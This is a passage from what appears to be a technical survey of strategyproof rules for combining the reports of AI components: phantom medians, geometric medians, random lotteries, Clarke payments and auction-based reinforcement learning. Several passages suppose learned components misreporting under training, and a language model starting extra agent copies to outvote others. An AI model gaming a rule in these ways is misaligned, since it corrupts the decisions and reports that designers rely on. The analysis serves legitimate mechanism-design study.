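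The statistician Francis Galton argued for the median in a 1907 paper in *Nature* called "One Vote, One Value". According to *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, he was thinking of a jury assessing damages and a committee deciding the size of a grant. A majority would reject any figure other than the median as too low or too high. The biography's chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes his complaint that the average gives voting power to "'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". Galton was worried about poor judgement, not strategy, but the median limits the effect of both because it doesn't depend on how far a report is from the middle.

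### Moulin's theorem

The median is one of a family of strategyproof rules that Moulin identified in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980). His theorem covers single-peaked preferences, under which each voter has a favourite point on a line and likes other points less the further they lie from it on either side. As the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) states the theorem, a rule for n voters is strategyproof, Pareto optimal and indifferent to who cast which vote if and only if it returns the median of the n reported favourites and n − 1 fixed points. The designer chooses these fixed points, which economists call phantom voters, before seeing any reports. If the designer gives up Pareto optimality but still uses only the voters' favourites, there are n + 1 phantoms instead.

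With three components there are two phantoms, and their positions make a large difference.

| Phantoms | All five points in order | Outcome | How the rule behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 0, 2, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | Ordinary median |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 2, 6, 8 | 2 | Takes the lowest report |
| 10 and 10 | 2, 6, 8, 10, 10 | 8 | Takes the highest report |
| 5 and 5 | 2, 5, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | Leaves 5 only if all components want to move the same way |
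| 3.33 and 6.67 | 2, 3.33, 6, 6.67, 8 | 6 | Matches the equilibrium under the mean |

The last row holds for any ideals. When components play strategically under the mean, those with ideals above the outcome report 10 and those below it report 0, so the outcome is either some component's ideal or a multiple of 3.33. For example, if the ideals are 2, 3 and 9, the strategic reports are 0, 0 and 10, with a mean of 3.33, and the phantom rule also gives 3.33. Switching from the mean to this rule therefore produces the same outcome as strategic reporting under the mean, but with honest reports. The survey says the rule approximates the mean of the ideals. With only three components the approximation can be rough, since the mean of 2, 3 and 9 is 4.67.

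Phantoms also help when the number of components is even, so that there is no single middle report. It is common to average the two middle reports, but *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) points out that this rule is not strategyproof. Two components with ideals of 4 and 8 would get 6 by reporting honestly, but the first could get 4 by reporting 0. With a phantom at 5, the outcome is 5, and neither component can improve on it by misreporting.

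If the number of components varies, the designer can set thresholds instead of phantoms. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) defines a version that gives each setting a required share, which never rises as the settings go up. The rule picks the lowest setting for which at least that share of components have their favourite at or below it. If the required share is a half for every setting, the rule picks the median favourite. If it is a tenth for every setting, the system drives faster than a given speed only if more than nine tenths of the components have favourites above that speed.

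The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to Moulin's rules because they only have to work for single-peaked rankings. One step of the proof relied on component A being able to rank x first, z second and y last. If the actions lie on a line in the order x, y, z, no single-peaked ranking puts y last, so the step fails. This restriction leaves four of the six possible rankings of three actions. For the 11 whole numbers from 0 to 10, only 1,024 of nearly 40 million rankings are single-peaked.

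The components in the running example happen to have single-peaked preferences when the actions are ordered x, y, z. A's values fall from 10 to 6 to 0, while B's and C's rise. The favourites of A, B and C are x, z and z, so the ordinary median is z. If the designer had placed both phantoms at y, the system would have chosen y, the median of x, y, y, z, z and the action with the highest total value. B could not have changed this by reporting (0, 0, 10), because its favourite would still have been z. But the designer would have needed a reason to expect, before seeing any reports, that y would be a good compromise.

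### When the preferences have a different shape

The guarantee fails if the components' true preferences are not single-peaked, even if the rule treats them as single-peaked. Suppose a robot can steer left, straight or right, and there is an obstacle straight ahead. One component values left at 10, straight at 0 and right at 9, because either turn avoids a collision. The second component's favourite is straight, and the third's is right. If all three report their true favourites, the median is straight. If the first component reports right instead, the median becomes right, and that component gets 9 instead of 0.

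If every component has a worst point and prefers actions further from it, then according to the survey, a strategyproof rule can choose between at most two options, one at each end of the line. People have such preferences about where a polluting factory is built, and components that avoid hazards may have them too.

A rule can also make overstatement useless in more complicated layouts. Suppose a robot has to stop somewhere in a system of corridors that branch but never form a loop, and each component likes positions less the further they are from its favourite along the corridors. The survey cites Gabrielle Demange's proof that with an odd number of voters, one position then beats every other in a majority vote. Choosing that position is strategyproof. If c wins and a component prefers d, its honest report already favours d over c, so no other report can give d more votes against c. A majority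 still prefers c, so d cannot win.

Sometimes the components can be ordered along a line even though the actions cannot. For example, several versions of one module might differ only in how heavily they penalise risk. If the number of versions is odd and, for every pair of actions, all versions below some level of caution prefer one action and all those above it prefer the other, the middle version's ranking matches the majority's on every pair. A system that follows the middle version is then strategyproof, and the designer does not need to know how the actions relate to one another.

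### Why the highest median is not strategyproof

The rule of picking the action whose reports have the highest median is not strategyproof, as an example with two actions shows.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| First component | 9 | 7 |
| Second component | 5 | 8 |
| Third component | 4 | 3 |
| Median | 5 | 7 |

With honest reports, b wins by 7 to 5. The first component prefers a. If it reports 0 for b instead of 7, the reports for b are 0, 8 and 3, their median is 3, and a wins. Any report for b below 5 would have been enough. The third component also prefers a and can make a win by overstating its score. If it reports 10 for a instead of 4, the median for a rises to 9, and a wins by 9 to 7.

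The median protects against misreporting when each component's objective is to bring the median itself close to its own number. Conitzer and colleagues state this condition in their rating example. Here, the components' objectives depend only on which action wins, and a less accurate median for b helps the first component. The same problem arises when people rate several chatbot answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest median rating, or when an ensemble takes the median Q-value of each action and then chooses the action with the largest median.

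The rule still resists some exaggeration. In the running example, the medians are 2 for x, 7 for y and 8 for z, so z wins. A cannot change this, because its reports of 6 for y and 0 for z are already below the medians. Raising its report for y would leave the median for y at 7, and lowering its report for z would leave the median for z at 8. Majority judgment, a voting method that gives each candidate its median grade, has the same partial protection. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, say only that it resists some natural manipulations. With just two actions, a designer can avoid the problem altogether by counting how many components prefer each one.

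### Combining several numbers at once

Some systems combine lists of numbers, such as the changes that several learners propose to a shared model. A single participant can move the mean of these lists to any point. Designers who want a more robust rule often use the geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the reports is smallest. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the rule in physical terms. Each participant pulls a point towards its own report with the same force, however far away the report is. The geometric median is where the pulls cancel. Moving a report further away in the same direction therefore has no effect, and even a colluding minority can shift the outcome only by a limited amount.

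A participant can still gain by changing the direction of its pull. Suppose there are three participants and one has reported a point extremely far to the right, so that its pull is always to the right. Three equal pulls cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart, so the outcome must lie on a fixed line through the second participant's report. The third participant's report determines where on that line the outcome falls. If the third participant reports honestly, the direction from the outcome to its target makes an angle of 60 degrees with the line. The point on the line nearest the target is sin 60°, or about 0.87, times as far from the target as this outcome. By reporting a suitable false target, the third participant can move the outcome to that point and bring it about 13% closer to its true target.

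El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, there is no limit to the factor by which a false report can bring the outcome closer to the target. Very large gains are possible when the other reports lie almost on a single line, because the outcome then moves easily along that line but hardly at all across it. The best false report is closer to the line than the true target is. If every participant responds in this way, the reports move even closer to the line, which strengthens the incentive to misreport. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious cycle in which participants in effect ignore everything except the most polarised dimension.

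They also prove a more reassuring result for many participants whose reports come independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. With high probability, no false report then brings the outcome closer by a factor of much more than 1 + α, where α depends on how unevenly the reports are spread. To calculate it, let Λ compare two directions away from the geometric median, namely the one in which the average distance to the reports curves upwards most sharply and the one in which it does so least. If Λ is 1, then α is 0. In general, α is at least

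(1 + Λ) / (2√Λ) − 1

which is 0.25 when Λ is 4 and about 4 when Λ is 100. Large gains also require a target in a very precise location, so they should be rare. A system with three components gets little comfort from this theorem, but one that combines updates from thousands of devices might.

The theorem assumes that participants care equally about every dimension. If they care most about the polarised ones, they have more to gain from misreporting. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that stretching the space before taking the geometric median can remove the incentive in large groups, but they leave open how to find the right amount of stretching. The right amount depends on what each participant cares about, so one choice may not suit all participants.

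### Combining forecasts

Probability forecasts are also lists of numbers, and a simpler method works when the outcomes have a natural order, such as low, medium and high damage. Laraki and Varloot convert each forecast into cumulative probabilities, which here are the chance that damage is low and the chance that it is at most medium. The rule then takes a median across the forecasts at each level.

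| | Low | Medium | High | At most low | At most medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 60% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Second component | 30% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| Third component | 10% | 20% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Median at each level | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 70% |

The last two columns show the medians, and subtracting each level's median from the next gives the combined forecast. If the third component raises its probability of high damage to 100%, its cumulative probabilities fall to zero, but the medians stay at 30% and 70%. With a plain average, the same change would have raised the combined probability of high damage from 37% to 47%.

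Laraki and Varloot call a rule level-strategyproof if no forecaster can move the combined probability at any level closer to the one it wants by misreporting. Their version with ordinary medians, the middlemost-cumulative, can discard a lot of disagreement. If one forecaster is certain of low damage, another of medium and a third of high, it puts all the probability on medium damage. Another version, the proportional-cumulative, gives each outcome a probability of one third in that case. With three equally weighted forecasters, it is equivalent to adding phantoms at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 at every level. The proportional-cumulative is the only level-strategyproof rule that splits the probability in proportion to the forecasters' weights when each is certain of one outcome.

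These rules encourage a component to report the combined forecast it wants, which may not be what it believes. Laraki and Varloot mention controversies over conflicts of interest on US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees. An adviser with a stake in a drug may want the official estimate of harm to be low, whatever the adviser privately thinks. Similarly, if AvoidWolf gets more reward whenever the rabbit overestimates the danger, it will want the combined probability of meeting the wolf to be 100%, so it will report 100%. The median limits how far this report can shift the result, but does not reveal AvoidWolf's true estimate.

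### Choosing a component or a pair at random

When there are three or more actions with no useful order, Gibbard's 1977 theorem implies that a strategyproof rule must rely on chance unless it gives all the power to one fixed component or lets only two actions win. Two rules that rely on chance, random dictatorship and a majority vote between two randomly drawn actions (random-pair majority), appeared earlier as the two sides of a coin toss. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) describes a third, under which each action's chance of winning is proportional to its Borda score. The table gives the probabilities for the running example.

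| Rule | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Random-pair majority | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Borda lottery | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4/9 |

If A multiplies its report by 4, none of these probabilities changes, because (40, 24, 0) ranks the actions in the same order as (10, 6, 0). B's report of (0, 0, 10) doesn't help either. It has no effect under random dictatorship, since z is already B's favourite. Under random-pair majority, it amounts to abstaining between x and y. If the system draws that pair, A votes for x, C votes for y, and a coin toss decides, whereas B's honest vote would have made y win. B's expected value falls from 7.7 to 6.5.

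Random-pair majority gives each action a probability proportional to the number of majority votes it would win. Researchers have rediscovered both this rule and the Borda lottery several times, apparently without knowing that Salvador Barberà had already described them.

The Borda lottery is strategyproof, although the ordinary Borda count is not. It is equivalent to drawing one component and two actions at random and taking whichever action the component ranks higher. A false ranking from A matters only when A is drawn, and then it can only replace the action that A prefers with the other one. In the earlier example with four actions, A changed the winner from z to y by reporting the ranking y, x, w, z. Under the lottery, the same misreport lowers A's expected value from 3.6 to 3.3.

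A designer may not want to leave a decision to chance when most components agree. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) proposes a rule called OMNI*, which picks an action for certain if a majority ranks it first. Otherwise, it picks at random, with equal probability, among the actions that at least one component ranks first. This rule is strategyproof only if components prefer their first choice to their second by a large enough margin. Suppose two of five components rank x first, two rank z first, and the fifth values x, y and z at 0, 10 and 9. If the fifth reports honestly, each action is chosen with probability one third, and its expected value is about 6.3. If it ranks z first instead, z has a majority and the component gets 9. It would do better to report honestly if its value for z were below 5.

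*Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) obtains more attractive rules by weakening the definition of strategyproofness. The weaker condition rules out a misreport only if the resulting lottery would be better under every set of numerical values consistent with the voter's ranking. Rules that satisfy it can always choose an action that beats all others by majority, when one exists, or come arbitrarily close to a deterministic voting rule. But a learned component has one particular set of values, so it may still benefit from a misreport, and training on its own reward could lead it to that misreport.

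### Coalitions and copies

Strategyproofness only prevents a component from gaining by misreporting alone, but Moulin showed that when preferences are single-peaked on a line, every strategyproof rule also prevents groups of voters from gaining by coordinating their reports. This still assumes that each member is rewarded only for how close the result is to its own ideal. Suppose instead that two components with ideals of 6 and 8 share a reward, which falls by 1 for each unit between the median and the first ideal and by 2 for each unit between the median and the second. If both report 8, the median rises from 6 to 8. The shared reward loses 2 from the first component's part and gains 4 from the second's, so training on it would encourage the first component to misreport.

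Random dictatorship does not prevent coordination even when rewards are separate. In the running example, all three components prefer y to the lottery, so they would gain by agreeing to name y as their favourite. Here the coordinated misreport improves the decision. But the agreement would be fragile, because honest reporting remains each component's best strategy. If the other two kept to the agreement, B could raise its expected value from 7 to 7.3 by naming z.

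Copies are a more serious problem. Conitzer and colleagues discuss false-name-proofness, meaning that nobody can benefit by taking part several times under different names. They note that this matters for votes over the internet, but not for a show of hands in a meeting. It matters little for the rabbit, whose designer decides the number of modules, but it could matter for a language model that can start further agents and give each one a vote. With ideals of 2, 6 and 8, two extra copies of the component with the ideal of 8 raise the median from 6 to 8. Under random dictatorship, one extra copy of A raises the chance of x from a third to a half.

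Some of Moulin's rules are immune to copies. If the system takes the lowest reported speed, a component with a higher ideal can't raise the speed by reporting that ideal ten times, and a component that already sets the speed doesn't need copies. A rule that keeps the output at 5 unless all reports are on the same side of 5 is also immune, provided the designer adds a phantom at 5 for each copy. Copies don't help under these rules because each component can already veto certain changes with a single report.

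Copies of an action can also change the result. In the running example, x loses to both of the other actions, so it never wins under random-pair majority. Suppose A can propose actions and adds x′, which is practically identical to x. One of the six possible pairs is now x and x′, and if the system draws it, A gets its favourite whatever the vote. A's expected value rises from 2 to 3.7, even though every component has ranked the actions honestly. Random dictatorship does not have this weakness, because the drawn component chooses its favourite however many copies of the other actions there are.

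### Components that want influence itself

Moulin's theorem assumes that a component's payoff depends on where the outcome lies. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, instead study human labelers who each try to maximise the total weight the system gives them over all rounds. In each round, the labelers estimate how likely one chatbot answer is to be better than another. The system combines their estimates and later observes which answer customers preferred.

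Under these conditions, taking the median no longer encourages honest reports. If the system adopts the middle report, a labeler gains weight by being in the middle, so an honest labeler with an unusual opinion gets none. Hao and Duan find that in equilibrium all the labelers report the same number, which can be any number between 0 and 1, even one that none of them believes. In the speed example, a component with an ideal of 2 whose only goal was to be selected would report 6 if it predicted that the others would report 6 and 8.

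They also show that the system's average regret does not approach zero as the number of rounds grows. Regret here is the squared error of the combined estimate minus the squared error of the most accurate labeler. In simulations with 100 labelers and randomly generated preferences, average regret stayed above zero whether the system used the median or the plain average.

This regret can arise even when every labeler is honest. Suppose one of three labelers is always right while the other two always honestly report 50%. The median is then 50%, with a squared error of 0.25 in every round, while the best labeler has no error. The plain average has a smaller error of about 0.11, but neither rule improves over time because neither uses the labelers' past accuracy. Hao and Duan instead reduce each labeler's weight according to its errors, which requires seeing the correct answer afterwards.

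Training can give a learned component the same incentive as these labelers if it rewards the component whenever the system adopts its report. This reward would favour larger numbers under the sum rule, and reports close to the other components' usual reports under the median. An ensemble trained this way under the median might look well behaved because it produces no extreme reports, even as its members lose the independent information that made them worth combining. Random dictatorship removes this incentive because each of three components has a one-in-three chance of selection whatever it reports. But a component rewarded only for being selected then has no incentive to report honestly either.

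## The view that components should pay for influence

A rule that ignores the sizes of the reports discards useful information, which is why random dictatorship never picks the compromise y in the running example. Proponents of payments would keep adding up the components' numbers and charge each component for the effect of its report. A component can still get its favourite action by inflating its numbers, but the charge then exceeds what it gains.

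The charge is a deduction from the component's reward during training. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, treats such payments as extra reward terms. It states the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem only for voting rules without payments.

### The Clarke payment

The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out the theory between 1961 and 1973. In Clarke's version, the rule picks the action with the largest sum of reports, and each component pays for the loss it causes the others. That loss is the highest sum the others' reports could reach if the component were absent, minus the sum of their reports for the chosen action.

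In the running example, B and C together value x at 2, y at 14 and z at 17. Without A, the system would pick z. A's honest report changes the choice to y, which gives B and C 14 instead of 17, so A pays 3. A values y at 6, so it gains 3 after the payment. If A inflates its report to get x, B and C receive only 2, so A pays 15 for an action it values at 10 and loses 5.

B and C pay nothing when everyone is honest, because the system would still pick y if either one were left out. If B reports (0, 0, 10), z wins, and A and C get 9 instead of 13. So B pays the difference of 4 and keeps 4, when it would have kept 7 by reporting honestly. The next table shows what each component would keep under each action if the other two were honest.

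| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's value minus its charge | 10 − 15 = −5 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| B's value minus its charge | 0 − 1 = −1 | 7 − 0 = 7 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| C's value minus its charge | 2 − 3 = −1 | 7 − 0 = 7 | 9 − 5 = 4 |

A's report affects which action wins but not the charge attached to each action. A keeps its own true value plus the others' reported values, minus a constant. The rule picks the action with the largest sum of reports, so if A reports honestly, it picks the action that leaves A with the most. This is true whatever B and C report, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

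The table also shows how payments avoid the limits set by the voting theorems. Without payments, components with values of (10, 6, 0) and (10, 1, 0) had no reason to submit different reports. With A's charges of 15 for x, 3 for y and 0 for z, the first does best with y, while the second does best with z, because y would leave it with −2. Each gets its best option by reporting honestly.

Clarke payments create much the same incentive as difference rewards, and B loses 3 by misreporting under both. But with Clarke payments, the designer can use the other components' reports instead of measuring the performance of the whole system.

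### From the bucket brigade to the second-price auction

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins a single item and pays the second-highest bid. This is the Clarke payment for one item, since the winner deprives the next bidder of it. Suppose a component values the item at 10 and the highest rival bid is 7. Any bid above 7 wins the item for 7, so raising the bid from 10 to 12 changes nothing, while lowering it to 5 gives up a gain of 3. If the component valued the item at 5, a bid of 8 would win at a loss of 2.

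In a learned system, the item being sold can be the right to act. In 1985 John Holland proposed the bucket brigade, in which components bid to change the state of the environment and the winner pays its bid to the previous winner. A reward at the end of a task passes back, step by step, to the components that made it possible. Jürgen Schmidhuber's later versions ensured that these transactions neither created nor destroyed credit. In 1996 Eric Baum observed that a component's best bid should equal the Q-value of its action. His system, Hayek, also added new components and removed those that ran out of money.

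Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, give this history and note that they know of no proof that the earlier bidding schemes led to the best behaviour of the whole system. They supplied a proof for a version with second-price auctions. In their design, each component stands for one action, such as moving the rabbit north. It therefore differs from modules like FindFood and AvoidWolf, which each have a view on every move. The components bid in every state, the winner acts, and it then sells the resulting state in the next auction. Its profit is

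reward + γ × (highest bid in the next state) − (second-highest bid in the current state)

where γ is the discount factor. Components that lose the auction get nothing and pay nothing.

The rabbit's walk to the food shows why the right bid is the Q-value. Suppose the rabbit reaches the food by moving north three times, and the episode then ends. The first two moves each earn a reward of −0.1, and the third earns 1.0. On the third step, winning is worth 1.0 to the north component, so it bids 1.0. On the second step, winning is worth −0.1 plus 0.9 times the next bid of 1.0, or 0.8. On the first step, it is worth −0.1 plus 0.9 times 0.8, or 0.62, which is FindFood's Q-value for moving north in the opening example. If every component bids its Q-value, the component with the best action wins each auction, and the system follows the best policy.

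Chang and Kaushik (2020), in *Decentralized reinforcement learning*, compare ordinary training, which adjusts every part of the system to serve one central objective, to a command economy. In the auction design, each component responds only to its own profit on the current step.

### Why the guarantee weakens

Chang and colleagues prove that honest bidding would be the unique dominant strategy if each component's value for winning were its Q-value under the best policy. But a designer who could supply those values would already know the best policy. When the system has to learn instead, a component's value for winning depends on how other components bid in the next auction.

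Suppose the highest bid on the rabbit's second step is 0.3 instead of 0.8. Moving north on the first step is then worth −0.1 plus 0.27, or 0.17. A component that still bids 0.62 will lose money if the second-highest bid is, say, 0.4. Bidding the Q-value is best only if the later components bid theirs, so the result is a Nash equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy.

Chang and colleagues prove a stronger result for tasks with a fixed last step. On that step the value of winning is the reward, so honest bidding is dominant. Once the last bids are honest, the values on the step before equal the Q-values, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step in turn. Honest bidding is therefore the only equilibrium left after repeatedly discarding bids that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

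Training does not discard bids in this orderly way, and it may settle on a bad equilibrium. Chang and colleagues give an example with two components that value winning at 1 and 2 but bid 100 and 0. The first exaggerates and wins, but it pays only the second's bid of 0, so it gains 1. The second would have to bid more than 100 to win, and would then pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither can gain by changing its own bid, although the wrong component acts every time.

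The proposed remedy is to duplicate every component. A component and its duplicate perform the same action, so at the honest equilibrium they make the same bid, and the winner pays exactly what it bid. Duplication also discourages inflated bids. If both copies of the first component bid 100 for something worth 1, the winner pays 100 and loses 99, so training lowers the bid.

This pressure depends on the copies bidding alike. If they bid independently, one copy can bid 100 while all the other components bid 0, and that is an equilibrium. Chang and colleagues made the copies share one bidding network, which rules this out except for random variation in the bids. They also tried separate networks for the copies and found little difference in overall performance, so such bad equilibria may be hard to reach in practice.

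### What trained bidders did

The simplest experiment had one decision and four actions, with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A random subset of components took part in each round, so even the weaker ones sometimes won and learned what winning was worth. Chang and colleagues compared four designs. In one, the winner received the reward and paid nothing, which gives every component a reason to bid as high as possible. The others were a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, and second-price auctions with and without duplicates.

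The second-price auction with duplicates produced the bids closest to the true values and the best decisions. Without duplicates, the bids were more spread out. A component worth 0.8 whose nearest rival bids 0.6 makes the same profit with any bid above 0.6, so its reward doesn't push the bid towards 0.8.

In tasks with several steps, an imprecise bid also affects the previous winner's income. Chang and colleagues tested three ways of settling each sale.

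| Payment rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Weakness without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid | Buyers gain by bidding less than their value |
| Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Highest bid | Sales create credit from nothing |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | Sellers may receive too little |

When components have exact duplicates and bid honestly, the highest and second-highest bids are equal, so all three rules give the same result. The rules gave different results in the experiments because the components drew their bids at random from learned distributions.

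The Chain environment had six states in a row, with a reward of 0.8 for reaching the last one within 20 steps. One type of component moved the system left and the other moved it right. Under the Vickrey rule, a winner could raise its bid without paying more, while the previous winner received the full bid. If the two highest bids were 0.9 and 0.5, the winner would pay 0.5 and the previous winner would receive 0.9, creating 0.4 from nothing. Chang and colleagues call this distortion a market bubble. The component for moving left came to bid more than the one for moving right, even though the best policy was always to move right. Duplicate components did not prevent this under the Vickrey rule.

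Components without duplicates learned to bid almost nothing under the other two rules. Under the bucket-brigade rule, the winner had no close rival and could win with a low bid. Under the credit-conserving rule, the seller received only the losing bid, so the value of the reward faded quickly along the chain. With duplicates, both rules passed the reward back to the start. The credit-conserving rule produced the bids closest to the Q-values and needed the least experience to learn the task.

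In the Duality environment, honest bids can still produce a poor policy. In one state, the system can stay put for a reward of 0.3 or move to a second state for 0.5. From the second state, one component can return to the first for another 0.5, while the other leads to endless losses and therefore bids 0. The best policy is to move back and forth. But without duplicates, the second-highest bid in the second state is 0, so the component that moves there receives nothing when it sells that state, and its honest bid is only the 0.5 reward for moving.

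The component that stays can resell the first state at the second-highest bid there, which is 0.5. With no discounting, staying is worth 0.3 plus 0.5, or 0.8, so this component wins every time and the system never moves. With duplicates, the second-highest bid in the second state matches the highest one, so moving there is worth its full value. In the experiment, the system with duplicates learned a better policy.

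Chang and colleagues also tried larger tasks. In one, the components rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits so that a fixed classifier could recognise them, and the system averaged 0.933 out of a possible 1. In another, the system had to open a door and reach a green goal, then adapt when the reward moved to a blue one. It adapted much faster than a single policy choosing among the same skills. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) reports that the auction system adapted 13.9 times more efficiently than a standard method when only the last of three decisions had to change.

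The results on honesty come from very small problems, with three to five training runs on each. They show that duplicates and the right payment rule can bring bids close to their true values. They don't show how the auction handles extreme exaggeration, because the bidding networks could only produce bids between 0 and 1.

### Markets of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds Baum's system with language-model agents that differ only in their written instructions. The winner of each auction pays its bid to the previous winner, and every agent pays regular rent. The system removes agents whose wealth falls below zero and replaces them with variations on successful agents or corrected versions of failed ones.

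The agents don't learn their bids, but bankruptcy can remove those that bid too much. A new agent gets a fixed bid slightly above those of its rivals in the first auction it can enter, so it is certain to win. If it then earns less than it pays, it eventually goes bankrupt.

On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, but its average was 43.9%. A single unrestricted agent using the same model scored 51.9%. Raising the rent, or changing the rewards in either direction, lowered the population's average to between 39.0% and 41.8%.

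Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, used language-model agents to test the payment rules from Chang's study. They object to exact duplicates because competition between duplicates drives profit to zero, which gives an agent no reason to take part. An owner would also not want to compete with a copy of its own agent. These objections matter when agents belong to different owners, but much less when one designer trains every component, since the designer can make the copies and a component can't leave.

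Gemp and colleagues first simulated a chain of translations in which each agent paid a small running cost. When each translation step had only one agent, the bucket brigade and the credit-conserving rule both failed. A buyer with no rival paid almost nothing, so the agents before it could not cover their costs and went bankrupt. The collapse spread as their exit left other buyers without rivals. The Vickrey rule kept the chain running, but only with outside subsidies, which reached $0.88 on one sale in a task with a final reward of $1. With four slightly different agents per step, all the bidding methods succeeded.

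For their other experiments, Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price rule, under which honest bids yield no profit. Each agent had a frozen language model and a small trained network that estimated the value of winning and chose what fraction of it to bid. In the most successful method, a win lowered this fraction and a loss raised it. The agents therefore learned to understate their values, but competition limited by how much. If two agents value winning at 1.0 and 0.9, the first can bid 0.91 and keep 0.09, and the agent with the higher value still wins.

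In a task that involved gathering evidence from several publishers, this market succeeded 73.4% of the time. A single agent with the same model succeeded 48.4% of the time, and one with a larger model 78.8%, at about ten times the market's cost. Poorly learned understatement can harm the whole system. When a second training method adjusted the bids directly to raise profit, the market's success rate fell to 40.0%. As competition increased, this method treated a narrow profit as a failure compared with earlier profits and pushed bids too low.

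These experiments do not show whether agents would bid honestly under a second-price rule, because Gemp and colleagues required honest bids in that case. *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025) uses the Clarke payment to charge language-model agents for sending messages. The agents bid for space within a shared length limit, and each winner pays for the messages it displaces. If two messages have bids of 8 and 5 and only one fits, the higher bidder pays 5.

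### Auctions over the words of one model

Another line of work, applied mainly to advertising, uses payments to combine several models' preferences into a single text. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) imagine an airline and a hotel that both want to influence an advertisement about Hawaii. Each has its own language model, which gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The advertisers also submit bids, and the system averages the models' probabilities with weights proportional to the bids.

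Suppose there are two possible tokens. The first advertiser's model gives one of them a probability of 80%, and the second's gives it 20%. Both advertisers bid 1, so the combined probability is 50%, compared with 20% if the first had bid nothing. The first advertiser pays only when its bid changes which token appears, which happens 30% of the time, and it then pays the lowest bid that would have made the change. On average, it pays about 0.12 per token.

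The method requires a monotone averaging rule, meaning that a higher bid always brings the result closer to the bidder's preferred distribution. Multiplying probabilities is not monotone. If two models both give a token a probability of 50% but disagree about the other two tokens, multiplication can raise the first token's probability to 56%, which is higher than either model's preferred value. A higher bid may therefore move some probabilities away from the bidder's preferred values.

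The two-token example suggests that an advertiser can gain influence more cheaply by exaggerating its model than by raising its bid. If the first advertiser submits a model that gives its preferred token 100%, the token's combined probability rises from 50% to 60%, for an average payment of about 0.15. To reach 60% with its real model, it would have to bid 2 and pay about 0.26. Dütting and colleagues, however, assume that the system knows each advertiser's real model, and they doubt that anyone could usefully misreport one.

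*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) removes the incentive to exaggerate with a method called MOSAIC. The system generates several complete replies, and each advertiser reports how much it values each one. The system then picks one at random, favouring replies with high total reported values and those that an ordinary model would be likely to give. The researchers rejected the standard Clarke payment because it guarantees honesty only if the system finds the best possible outcome, and no system can search every possible text.

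Their payment rule makes honesty a dominant strategy however few replies the system generates. Leaving aside the ordinary model's preferences, an honest advertiser's expected profit is

τ log Σ exp(S(a)/τ) − τ log Σ exp(S₋ᵢ(a)/τ)

where S(a) is the sum of all the reports for reply a, S₋ᵢ(a) is the same sum without advertiser i, and τ sets how random the choice is.

The same formula works for the running example when the system chooses at random, as in the calculation of A's training gradient (β = 0.1 there corresponds to τ = 10). With an honest report, A gets an average value of 4.8, pays 0.7 and keeps 4.1. If A multiplies its report by 4, its average value rises to 8.0, but it pays 8.1 and ends up slightly below zero. With a plain Clarke payment, A could gain by overstating y, because the system would then choose the action with the highest total value more often.

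In tests with two advertisers and 50 user queries, 20 candidate replies were enough to get close to the ideal distribution. Soumalias and colleagues assumed honest reports in these tests, so the case for honesty depends on their proof. They also point out that, unlike in auctions for ordinary goods, an advertiser that stays out is still affected by the reply, which may favour a rival. No payment rule in this setting can guarantee every advertiser a non-negative profit while keeping reports honest and approaching the ideal distribution.

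### Components that care who wins

Modules such as FindFood and AvoidWolf have a stake in the outcome even when they lose, and language-model components may too. Chang's auction, however, assigns every loser a profit of zero. Suppose A, B and C bid in a second-price auction for the right to choose among x, y and z. A would choose x, and winning is worth 10 to A. B and C would both choose z, and stopping A is worth 8 to B and 7 to C. If they bid these amounts, A wins, pays 8 and chooses x, which has the lowest total value.

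B and C lose a total of 15 and could have outbid A together, but neither would gain by outbidding A alone. B also has no single honest bid, because winning is worth 8 to it if A would otherwise win and nothing if C would. The Clarke payment avoids these problems because each component reports a value for every action, regardless of which component proposes it. This means y can be selected even though no component would have chosen it.

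### Collusion and duplicates

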